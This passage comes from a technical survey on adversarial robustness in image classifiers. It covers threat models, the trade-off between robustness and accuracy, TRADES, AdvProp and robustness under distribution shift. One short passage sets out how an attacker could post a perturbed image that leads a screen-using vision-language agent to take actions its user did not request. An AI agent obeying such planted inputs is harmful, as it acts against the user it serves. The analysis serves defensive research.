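Ad-blocking is the usual example. A website's owner wants readers to see an advertisement that their ad-blocker fails to recognise, and the advertiser won't pay for one that looks damaged. The ad-blocker runs on readers' computers, so the owner can get a copy and attack it with full knowledge of how it works. Kang and colleagues state that advertisers already perturb pixels to defeat ad-blockers, but they give no instance and only cite a paper by Tramèr and four co-authors on defeating blockers that recognise advertisements by appearance.

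The norm ball leaves out most of what an advertiser can do to evade an ad-blocker. Advertisers design their own images, so they can try new colours, borders and layouts until one gets through, then show that version to millions of readers. An ad-blocker that withstands norm-bounded perturbations of 75% of advertisements may therefore still fail to keep ads from readers. Robustness inside the ball is necessary if the blocker receives the pixels as sent, but it is only a small part of what the blocker needs.

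People who want to get a copyrighted or prohibited picture past a matching system have even more freedom, because their audience will tolerate visible edits, as viewers of pirated boxing do in Gilmer's content-preserving class. Matching systems should also resist invisible changes, since an uploader can make them, but a designer who concentrated on the norm ball would miss ordinary edits that require no expertise.

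A norm ball is a better model of an attacker who alters an innocent picture to match a prohibited one, so that another person's upload is blocked. The altered picture must still look innocent, or nobody will share it. Even then, the attacker can choose which picture to start from, while a norm ball only limits changes to a given picture.

Artists are unusual because they make the perturbations themselves. Some add faint patterns to their work before publishing it, hoping that image generators trained on it will fail to learn their style. They start from a particular picture and want it to look unchanged, which is almost exactly Gilmer's indistinguishable class. A norm is still only a rough guide to what viewers will accept, because the same l_∞ change that disappears in a tangle of leaves may be obvious in a clear sky. An artist would therefore want a measure that allows more change in some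 places than others.

The artist also has to act first. Once the picture is public, whoever trains the generator can blur it, resize it or switch to a different model, and the artist can't revise the copies already downloaded. So even if a norm-bounded perturbation works against today's model, the protection may not last. Making the generator more robust to such perturbations would help the party the artist is trying to stop.

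The newest candidate is an image shown to a vision-language agent, a model that looks at a computer screen and clicks or types on a user's behalf. An attacker could post a picture altered so that the agent takes an action its user didn't ask for. The picture has to look harmless only if the user is watching. Otherwise, a plain written instruction might work as well as a hidden pattern.

The user has never seen the original picture, so the attacker's version has to look harmless but doesn't have to stay close to the original. The attacker can pick any plausible picture and alter it much more than an 8/255 budget allows, as long as the result passes for a photograph or an illustration. However, the agent may receive a resized screenshot in which the attacker controls only a picture in one corner. A norm ball around the whole screenshot then allows too little change in that corner and too much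 everywhere else. Limiting the changes to one region, with a large budget inside it, would describe this threat better.

### What a good proxy would have to predict

Robust accuracy is much easier to measure than the success of real attackers. It is a good proxy if defenders who choose the model with higher robust accuracy usually get the system that is harder to attack. Showing that robust models are harder to attack than undefended ones is a much weaker result, since it doesn't justify trying to raise robust accuracy further.

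The figures from Kang's second study allow a small test of this kind, with unseen distortions in place of real attacks. Ranking the six models trained on l_2 perturbations by l_2 score gives the same order as ranking them by their average on unseen attacks. For the six trained on l_∞ perturbations, the rank correlation between the l_∞ score and that average is only about 0.3, so the l_∞ score, which far more papers report, was a poor proxy in this experiment. Each comparison covers only six models, and both would need checking against attacks that people use.

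A convincing test would start from a named system and its attackers' goal, as Gilmer and colleagues asked. It would compare many models with similar clean accuracy but different norm-bounded scores, and let skilled attackers adapt to each one by any means. It would record how much time, money or access the attackers need, because almost every model fails eventually. It would also compare the models with cheaper measures, such as limits on queries or a second scanner. If a query limit hinders attackers more than adversarial training does, high robust accuracy is of little use to the defender, even if it correctly predicts which models are harder to attack.

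Dyrmishi's measurements suggest a quick check before choosing a training method. A defender who has kept examples of past attacks can compare them with the perturbations used in norm-bounded training. If the attacks move the inputs in a similar direction and stay inside the ball, as they did for botnet traffic, norm-bounded training is worth trying. If they go far outside it, as they did for malware, the defender would do better to train on the attacks themselves, though attackers may have changed their methods by the time the new model is ready.

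## Whether robustness costs or improves accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on new, unmodified images. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on such images by 7.9 percentage points. Such losses are the main problem for anyone who studies robustness to improve generalisation, because if smoother functions generalise better, adversarially trained networks should be more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable or a fault of current training methods.

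### The size of the loss

The loss of clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one CIFAR-10 architecture against l_∞ perturbations at three budgets, once on perturbed images alone and once on batches in which half the images were unmodified. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the training budget.

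| Budget | Perturbed images only | Half perturbed, half unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.20% / – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% / 69.92% | 90.13% / 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% / 57.79% | 88.27% / 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% / 41.93% | 84.72% / 37.56% |

Even a perturbation budget of 2/255, under 1% of a pixel's range, lowered clean accuracy by about two and a half points. Mixing in unmodified images recovered some clean accuracy, but at 8/255 robust accuracy fell by nearly as much.

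On MNIST, the same group found no loss of accuracy when the perturbation budget was small. When they trained on only a few MNIST digits, adversarial training even improved clean accuracy, as one would expect if perturbed copies were useful extra data. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

In Bunzel's 2026 snapshot of RobustBench, the ten most robust ImageNet models average 13 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier. This gap overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because it compares an average with the single best result and the models differ in more than their robustness. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same network. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, scored 81.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training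 and 78.2% after adversarial training at a budget of 4/255.

### A task in which the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which every accurate classifier is fragile. The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The many other features, say 10,000, are weak, and each is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

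A single weak feature is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier using this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an l_∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This changes the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

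No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

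The factor of 19 arises because the attack makes some inputs indistinguishable from ordinary inputs of the other class. It gives the weak features the same distribution they have in the other class, so an attacked input whose strong feature is right looks like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. No classifier can label both correctly. These attacked inputs make up 95% of all attacked inputs, while the ordinary inputs they resemble make up 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier can therefore gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gives up.

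More training data wouldn't help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. The paper also proves that adversarial training of a linear support vector machine finds the classifier that uses only the strong feature. Clean accuracy falls by about five points even though the training succeeds.

The mislabelled-data experiment by Ilyas's group suggests that images may contain weak but useful patterns of this sort. One objection is that people recognise pictures both accurately and robustly, so accuracy and robustness must be compatible. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

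### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. If two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, no image lies within ε of both, so a classifier can give each one's correct label to every image within ε of it. They measured the smallest l_∞ distance between differently labelled images in four datasets.

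In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images is 0.212 apart, and the closest pair of a test image and a training image is 0.220 apart. The usual budget of 8/255 requires a separation of only about 0.063. MNIST, a reduced version of ImageNet, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, also met this requirement easily. The researchers first had to exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images from two of the datasets.

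They then proved that separated classes always allow an accurate and robust classifier. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\operatorname{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all possible inputs of class i and dist is the distance to the nearest of them. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. An input of class y scores 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. Moving it by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so y still has the lowest score. The function is also smooth, with a slope of at most 1/r.

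Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" to image classification. Mangal and colleagues build on this result to argue that, in theory, a classifier can be accurate, robust and efficient to certify.

The theorem, however, concerns all possible images of each class, while the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but it matters more than they suggest, because the task that Tsipras's group constructed would pass the same test even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on it. Among 50,000 examples from the version with 10,000 weak features, the closest two from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, and separation at a budget of 0.06 requires a difference of only 0.12. In high dimensions, two unrelated inputs nearly always differ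 widely in at least one feature, which is enough to make the l_∞ distance between them large.

Yang and colleagues also object that the classes in that task overlap, because a Gaussian has no outer limit, whereas real image classes do not overlap. Their claim about real classes is plausible for photographs, because people can still tell what a slightly perturbed picture shows. But it is a judgement that distances between samples can't establish.

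### Learning a robust classifier from limited data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, a network has to find it from a limited number of examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many examples this takes in a simple case. Inputs with d features come from two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ of at most about d^{1/4}.

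One labelled example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For robustness at an l_∞ budget ε, with the noise at its maximum, the number of examples n has to satisfy roughly

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\;n\;\le\;c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning method, however much computation it uses.

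Suppose each input has 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier built from one example is right about 99.99% of the time. Its weights are mostly noise, but on a fresh input the effects of 10,000 unrelated errors nearly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can make all the errors add up, and a change of 0.25 per feature reduces accuracy to about half. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight is a fifth as large, and the same attack almost never succeeds.

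The number of examples needed depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose features are all exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can first round each feature to the nearer value, which undoes any l_∞ change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits are similar. Adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

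Their CIFAR-10 network learned to classify its whole training set correctly even under attack, yet its robust accuracy on test images was 47%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Both results suggest that a lack of data limits robustness, but neither explains why clean accuracy should fall.

### How correct extra examples can do harm

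The fall in clean accuracy is puzzling because adversarial training only adds correctly labelled examples, provided the perturbations don't change what the pictures show. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding such examples can still make a model less accurate when it has too little data to determine all its parameters.

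They illustrate this with a linear model that has three inputs. The right answer is always the value of the first input, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 0), and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. From the single example (0, 0, 1), with answer 0, it chooses (0, 0, 0). When it also gets the example (1, 1, 0), with the correct answer 1, it chooses (½, ½, 0).

The first weight has moved closer to its true value and the second further away. If the first two inputs are independent, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The extra example was correct, but because the learner is biased towards small weights, fitting it put weight on the second input, which varies a lot and should have had no influence.

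With enough varied examples, the data determine every weight, and adversarial training no longer lowers accuracy. In line with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the labelled training set grew.

This seems to contradict Tsipras's group, who found that adversarial training did best with little data. A proof by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan's paper cites, may reconcile the two findings. In their simple setting, the gap first widens as data increase and then narrows to nothing, provided the perturbations are too weak to change the right answer. With stronger perturbations, the gap never closes. Tsipras's and Raghunathan's groups may have observed different parts of the same curve, although they also used different perturbations.

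Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, which gets the extra examples from unlabelled images. An ordinary network labels the images, then a second network trains adversarially on the newly labelled images and the original data. The table shows the effect of adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step gradient attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

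| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, so the original loss of clean accuracy was not a fixed consequence of robustness. But they also improved the ordinary network. The gap in clean accuracy between networks trained on the same data fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, which doesn't show whether it would ever reach zero.

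The loss of clean accuracy also depends on what the network is trained to resist. When the same researchers trained against rotations and shifts, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised the two figures further, to 95.8% and 75.1%. The loss is therefore specific to norm-bounded training on these images.

### TRADES

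Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave designers a setting to adjust this balance. They split a model's robust error into its error on unmodified inputs and its boundary error, which is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary.

Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. For a network with several classes, the usual form is

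$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where f_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and D measures how different two such lists are. The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises any change in the answer, right or wrong, and uses no label, much like the penalty in Miyato's virtual adversarial training. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

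Zhang and colleagues use an artificial task to show why the balance between accuracy and robustness can matter. The inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, whether or not anyone attacks. Yang's theorem doesn't apply to this task because the classes touch each other.

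Yang's group trained TRADES with three values of β on their reduced version of ImageNet. Ordinary training gave 93.47% clean accuracy. With β at 1, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 92.27% and a robust accuracy of 79.90%. Increasing β to 3 lowered clean accuracy to 90.75% and raised robust accuracy to 82.28%. At 6, clean accuracy dropped to 88.92% with no further gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by almost five points between the lowest and highest settings, while clean accuracy fell by only half a point. The robust accuracies come from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack would probably lower them.

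Raghunathan's experiments show that other choices can matter more than β. TRADES without extra images reached 84.0% clean accuracy and 55.4% robust accuracy. Robust self-training with ordinary adversarial training did better on both measures, and TRADES with the extra images reached 89.7% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also measured smoothness by searching near each test image for the steepest change in the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 the average was about 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with the highest β. But the smoother networks had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. On unmodified images, the gap was 6.2 points for the ordinary network and 16.3 after adversarial training. The theory of linear classifiers predicts the opposite. The researchers concluded that making networks smooth, "at least through these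 methods", seems to hurt generalisation.

Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout still did better on clean images, at 96.66%. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10. Current methods therefore cause some of the loss, but these experiments don't show that they cause all of it.

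### When adversarial examples improve accuracy

Xie and colleagues were interested only in accuracy. They suspected that adversarial training lowers it because perturbed images have different statistics from ordinary ones. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their mean and variance across the current batch of images. If a batch mixes ordinary and perturbed images, the resulting mean and variance suit neither.

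Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of normalisation layers:

1. Take a batch of ordinary images and compute perturbed copies, using the second set of layers.
2. Run the ordinary images through the main layers and the perturbed copies through the second set.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both kinds of image share outside the normalisation layers.
4. After training, discard the second set.

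The perturbations were small, between 1 and 4 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. AdvProp also improved scores on corrupted images.

*Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the five-step version takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training. A fair test would compare it with other uses of the same computation, such as training a larger network or training for longer.

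Small budgets and mixed data can't fully explain the gain. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras's group also mixed ordinary and perturbed images at a budget of 2/255, and still lost about two points of clean accuracy. The separate normalisation layers probably matter, and the larger networks and dataset may too. Xie and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, training on perturbed images first and ordinary images afterwards. With this approach, EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above ordinary training, but the smaller B3 did slightly worse than with ordinary training.

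In both approaches, the finished network is adjusted to ordinary images and doesn't have to withstand an attack. The perturbed images seem to act as a demanding form of data augmentation, which discourages the network from memorising its training set. That supports the old idea that adversarial examples can regularise a model, but it doesn't show that a robust model generalises better.

Virtual adversarial training also improves accuracy, mainly when labels are scarce and unlabelled images are plentiful, but its penalty can evidently reduce accuracy when extended to larger perturbations. Raghunathan's comparison included a method that extends it this way. With 500,000 unlabelled images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the method had a robust accuracy of 56.5% but a clean accuracy of only 83.2%, less than adversarial training achieved without the extra images.

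In language models, the perturbations usually apply to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. FreeLB and SMART, two methods for adapting a pretrained model to a particular task, train it to tolerate small changes to these numbers, and both improved scores on standard tests of language understanding. Someone typing a message can't make such changes, because an arbitrary list of numbers doesn't correspond to any word, so the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on resistance to an attack that anyone could carry out. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes similar gains in semi-supervised learning and in models that combine images with text.

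### Larger models and more data

Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since 2017. The best CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's 2026 snapshot beats Mądry's robust network by 6.3 points on clean accuracy and by almost 30 on robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is within two points of that of the ordinary network Mądry's group used for comparison. If there were a strict trade-off between the two measures and everything else had been held fixed, they could not both have risen.

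Larger networks and more data probably account for part of the progress, as Bartoldson's extrapolation and LipNeXt's certified results suggest. But these results don't show how much accuracy is lost to robustness at a given scale. Measuring that requires training an ordinary network of the same size on the same data, as Raghunathan's group did, and a leaderboard of robust models lacks this comparison. On CIFAR-10, the gap could also shrink simply because ordinary networks have little room left to improve. ImageNet is a better test, and the most robust models there are still well behind ordinary ones in clean accuracy.

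## Whether robust models cope better with shifted data

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images might be worth accepting if robust models did better when the images change. Accuracy falls even without an attacker when fog settles on a road, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a company reuses an old model for a new task. A network that relies less on faint patterns might lose less accuracy then.

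Researchers have tested whether robust models cope better with three kinds of change, with very different results. Common corruptions damage existing test images with noise, blur, fog or compression. Natural shifts replace the test set with unmodified photographs collected in a different way. In transfer learning, a network trained on one task performs another, usually after further training.

### Controlling for clean accuracy

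*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. All 78 models with ordinary training did worse on it than on the original, but their original scores predicted their new ones almost perfectly.

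A higher score on shifted data may therefore only mean that a model is better in general. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

where β(x) is the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. They estimate β by fitting a line through the ordinary models, after stretching both scales near 0% and 100%.

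Suppose one model's accuracy drops from 80% on clean data to 75% on shifted data, and another's drops from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with those clean accuracies usually reach 71% and 80% on the shifted data, the first model has an effective robustness of +4 points and the second −4, even though the second is more accurate on the shifted data.

Effective robustness can also be misleading, because a training method could lower accuracy on both standard and shifted data and still leave a model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a model's accuracy on shifted data. A useful method should improve both measures. An adversarially trained model, for example, can be well above the line and still be less accurate on shifted data than the ordinary model it would replace.

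### Noise, fog and contrast

CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five strengths. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry's adversarially trained network on it and found an average accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. The robust network was less accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy can't explain the gain. But it did much worse than the ordinary network in fog and at low contrast. At the highest strength, its accuracy was 44% in fog and 55% at low contrast, compared with 77% and 86% for the ordinary network.

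In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues repeated the comparison and added AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of image edits such as rotation and shearing. They removed from AutoAugment the edits that appear in the benchmark. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
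|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 87 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 83 | 92 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 85 | 91 | 81 |
| Brightness | 95 | 87 | 92 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 | 72 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 77 | 57 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 | 77 | 81 | 83 | 86 |

The size of each gain or loss depends partly on the ordinary network used for comparison. The robust network scored 77% on contrast in both studies, but the ordinary network scored 92% in Ford's and 82% in Yin's, so the apparent loss was 15 points in the first and 5 in the second.

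The choice of summary score can even reverse the result. Many papers report the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's error on each corruption by a baseline model's error and averages the ratios. With the ordinary network as the baseline at 100, the robust network had a worse mCE of 108, although its average accuracy was higher. AutoAugment's mCE was 64. In fog, the robust network's error was 27.4%, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary network, a ratio of 2.7. On glass blur, its error was 19.8%, compared with 43.2%, a ratio of 0.46. Its average accuracy over these two corruptions was three points higher than the ordinary network's, but its average error ratio was about 1.6.

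Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with Fourier analysis, which breaks an image into waves. Low-frequency waves vary gradually across the image, and high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next. Random noise contains much more high-frequency content than photographs do, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies.

Researchers added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an l_2 norm of 4, and measured each network's error rate. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both made networks much more resistant to high frequencies but less resistant to the lowest ones. When they added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

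Adversarial training seems to teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. Ford's half-space calculation predicts that a network will be more accurate in Gaussian noise if its decision boundary is farther from the inputs, but it gives no reason to expect the same in fog.

Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same average mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies.

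### Smaller budgets

Mądry's network was trained at the usual budget of 8/255, which researchers had chosen for studying attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tried other budgets on a smaller network. Ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training at 8/255 gave 73.8%, and adversarial training at 1/255 gave 82.7%. An l_2 budget of 0.1 gave 83.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points.

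Many earlier papers concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions, but they tested published robust models without adjusting the perturbation budget. As the budget grows, clean accuracy falls, and eventually accuracy on corrupted images falls too. The most robust model on a leaderboard is therefore probably not the best one for corrupted images.

It is surprising that training with such small perturbations helps at all, because most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are at least ten times larger. Their average l_2 sizes range from 0.43 to 12.95, depending on type and strength. Smoothness at the training points doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because a gradient penalty like Drucker and LeCun's helped much less when Kireev and colleagues tried it.

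They also found that a network trained only on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level, and did worse on both cleaner and noisier images. Leaving half of each batch clean raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training did not have this problem, perhaps because it covers every perturbation up to the limit, while Gaussian noise in high dimensions nearly always has about the same length.

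On larger images, the benefit of adversarial training almost disappeared. Using 100 ImageNet classes, Kireev and colleagues measured 47.5% accuracy on corrupted images after ordinary training and 48.4% after l_2 adversarial training, even with the best perturbation budget they found. The full version of AugMix, a data augmentation method, reached 59.3%. AugMix also scored well above adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, at 88.6%.

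Adversarial training can be combined with data augmentation methods such as AugMix. Kireev and colleagues designed a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal activations as well as the pixels, which approximates a perceptual distance with little computation. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on the ImageNet classes.

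More recent figures also suggest that milder adversarial training is better for corrupted images. In *Generalist++* (2025), a wide network trained only on l_∞ attacks scored 42.1% on CIFAR-100 images at the highest corruption strength, while one that combined this training with ordinary training scored 46.4%. The difference was only about one point for a smaller network.

### AdvProp and plain data augmentation

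AdvProp, which trains with separate normalisation layers for perturbed images, did much better on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues tested it on EfficientNets of eight sizes and three difficult test sets: ImageNet-C, which has the same 15 types of corruption; Stylized-ImageNet, which changes images' textures but keeps their shapes; and ImageNet-A, which contains unmodified photographs that a standard network had misclassified. AdvProp improved all eight networks on all three test sets. For the largest network, mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 59.4 to 52.9, and accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6% on Stylized-ImageNet and from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A.

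Part of this improvement doesn't depend on the separate layers. When Xie and colleagues mixed ordinary and perturbed images without them, again with a small perturbation budget, the same network got about 40% to 70% of each gain.

AdvProp also raised this network's clean accuracy by 0.7 points, so some of the gains on difficult images could just reflect a better model. This probably explains most of the 7.0-point gain on ImageNet-A. That test set consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so slightly better models improve on it quickly. Taori and colleagues found that among models better than a ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. At that rate, the 0.7-point rise in clean accuracy would account for at least 5.6 of the 7.0 points.

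The gain on corrupted images is harder to attribute to higher clean accuracy. Going from the fourth-largest ordinary EfficientNet to the largest raises clean accuracy by about 1.5 points but improves mean corruption error (mCE) by only 1.3. AdvProp improved mCE by 6.5 with less than half that increase in clean accuracy.

It is less clear whether AdvProp is better than plain augmentation. All of Xie's networks used AutoAugment, so AdvProp's gains came on top of it, but the paper compares the two methods separately only on clean images. In Kireev's tests on CIFAR-10-C, AdvProp reached 82.9% accuracy, about the same as simple adversarial training with small perturbations, while even the basic version of AugMix reached 86.6%. *Fast AdvProp* concedes that AdvProp's heavy computation also makes such comparisons seem unfair.

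Scores on ImageNet-C need some caution because its creators released the corrupted images as JPEG files, and the compression adds faint artefacts. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network under the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the released files, which look almost the same to a person.

### Newly collected photographs

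Corruptions are artificial, and a model that resists them may not cope with ordinary differences between photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this on seven natural shifts. Four were new datasets, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. Two tested consistency across video frames, and the seventh was ImageNet-A.

On the new datasets, 86 models that used a robustness method, such as adversarial training, mostly stayed close to the line for ordinary models. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to norm-bounded attacks and 0.24 with accuracy on corrupted images. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the benefit was small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it cut the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

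Adversarial training looked more useful on video. The test takes a frame that a model should recognise and counts the model's worst result among the neighbouring frames. These frames look nearly identical to people, so this is the natural shift most like a small perturbation. Robust models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other, meaning that they lost less accuracy from frame to frame than ordinary models with equally low clean accuracy would. But among ResNet-50 networks, their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one would usually produce more wrong answers, even on the worst frames.

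ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, is an exception. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. AdvProp had an effective robustness of 7.5 points. Drawings and sculptures often lack an object's natural texture, so a network that relies less on fine detail could plausibly do better on them. However, the first network also had special layers for removing noise from its activations, so adversarial training may not explain all of its improvement.

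Someone worried about attackers would instead ask whether robust accuracy itself survives a shift. Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *OODRobustBench*, attacking 706 robust models under 23 shifts in the data and with six kinds of attack that the models hadn't been trained to resist. Robust accuracy fell sharply but predictably under shift. Models with higher robust accuracy on ordinary test data also tended to have higher robust accuracy on shifted data, and the relationship was roughly linear.

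This is compatible with Taori's result, because Li's group compared robust accuracy before and after a shift, while Taori's tested whether resistance to attacks predicts how well a model handles unattacked photographs. Li's result means that a defender can use a leaderboard to choose between robust models, but should expect the winner to be less robust in use than on the leaderboard. Li and colleagues also extrapolated from the straight line and predicted that existing training methods are unlikely to reach high robust accuracy under shift.

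### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious cues, which are patterns that go with the label in the training data without being part of the object, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained image classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did.

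Their theoretical argument concerns linear regression with two groups of features, core and spurious. For example, suppose the right answer equals a core feature with a standard deviation of 1, and a spurious feature equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of 0, and makes no errors.

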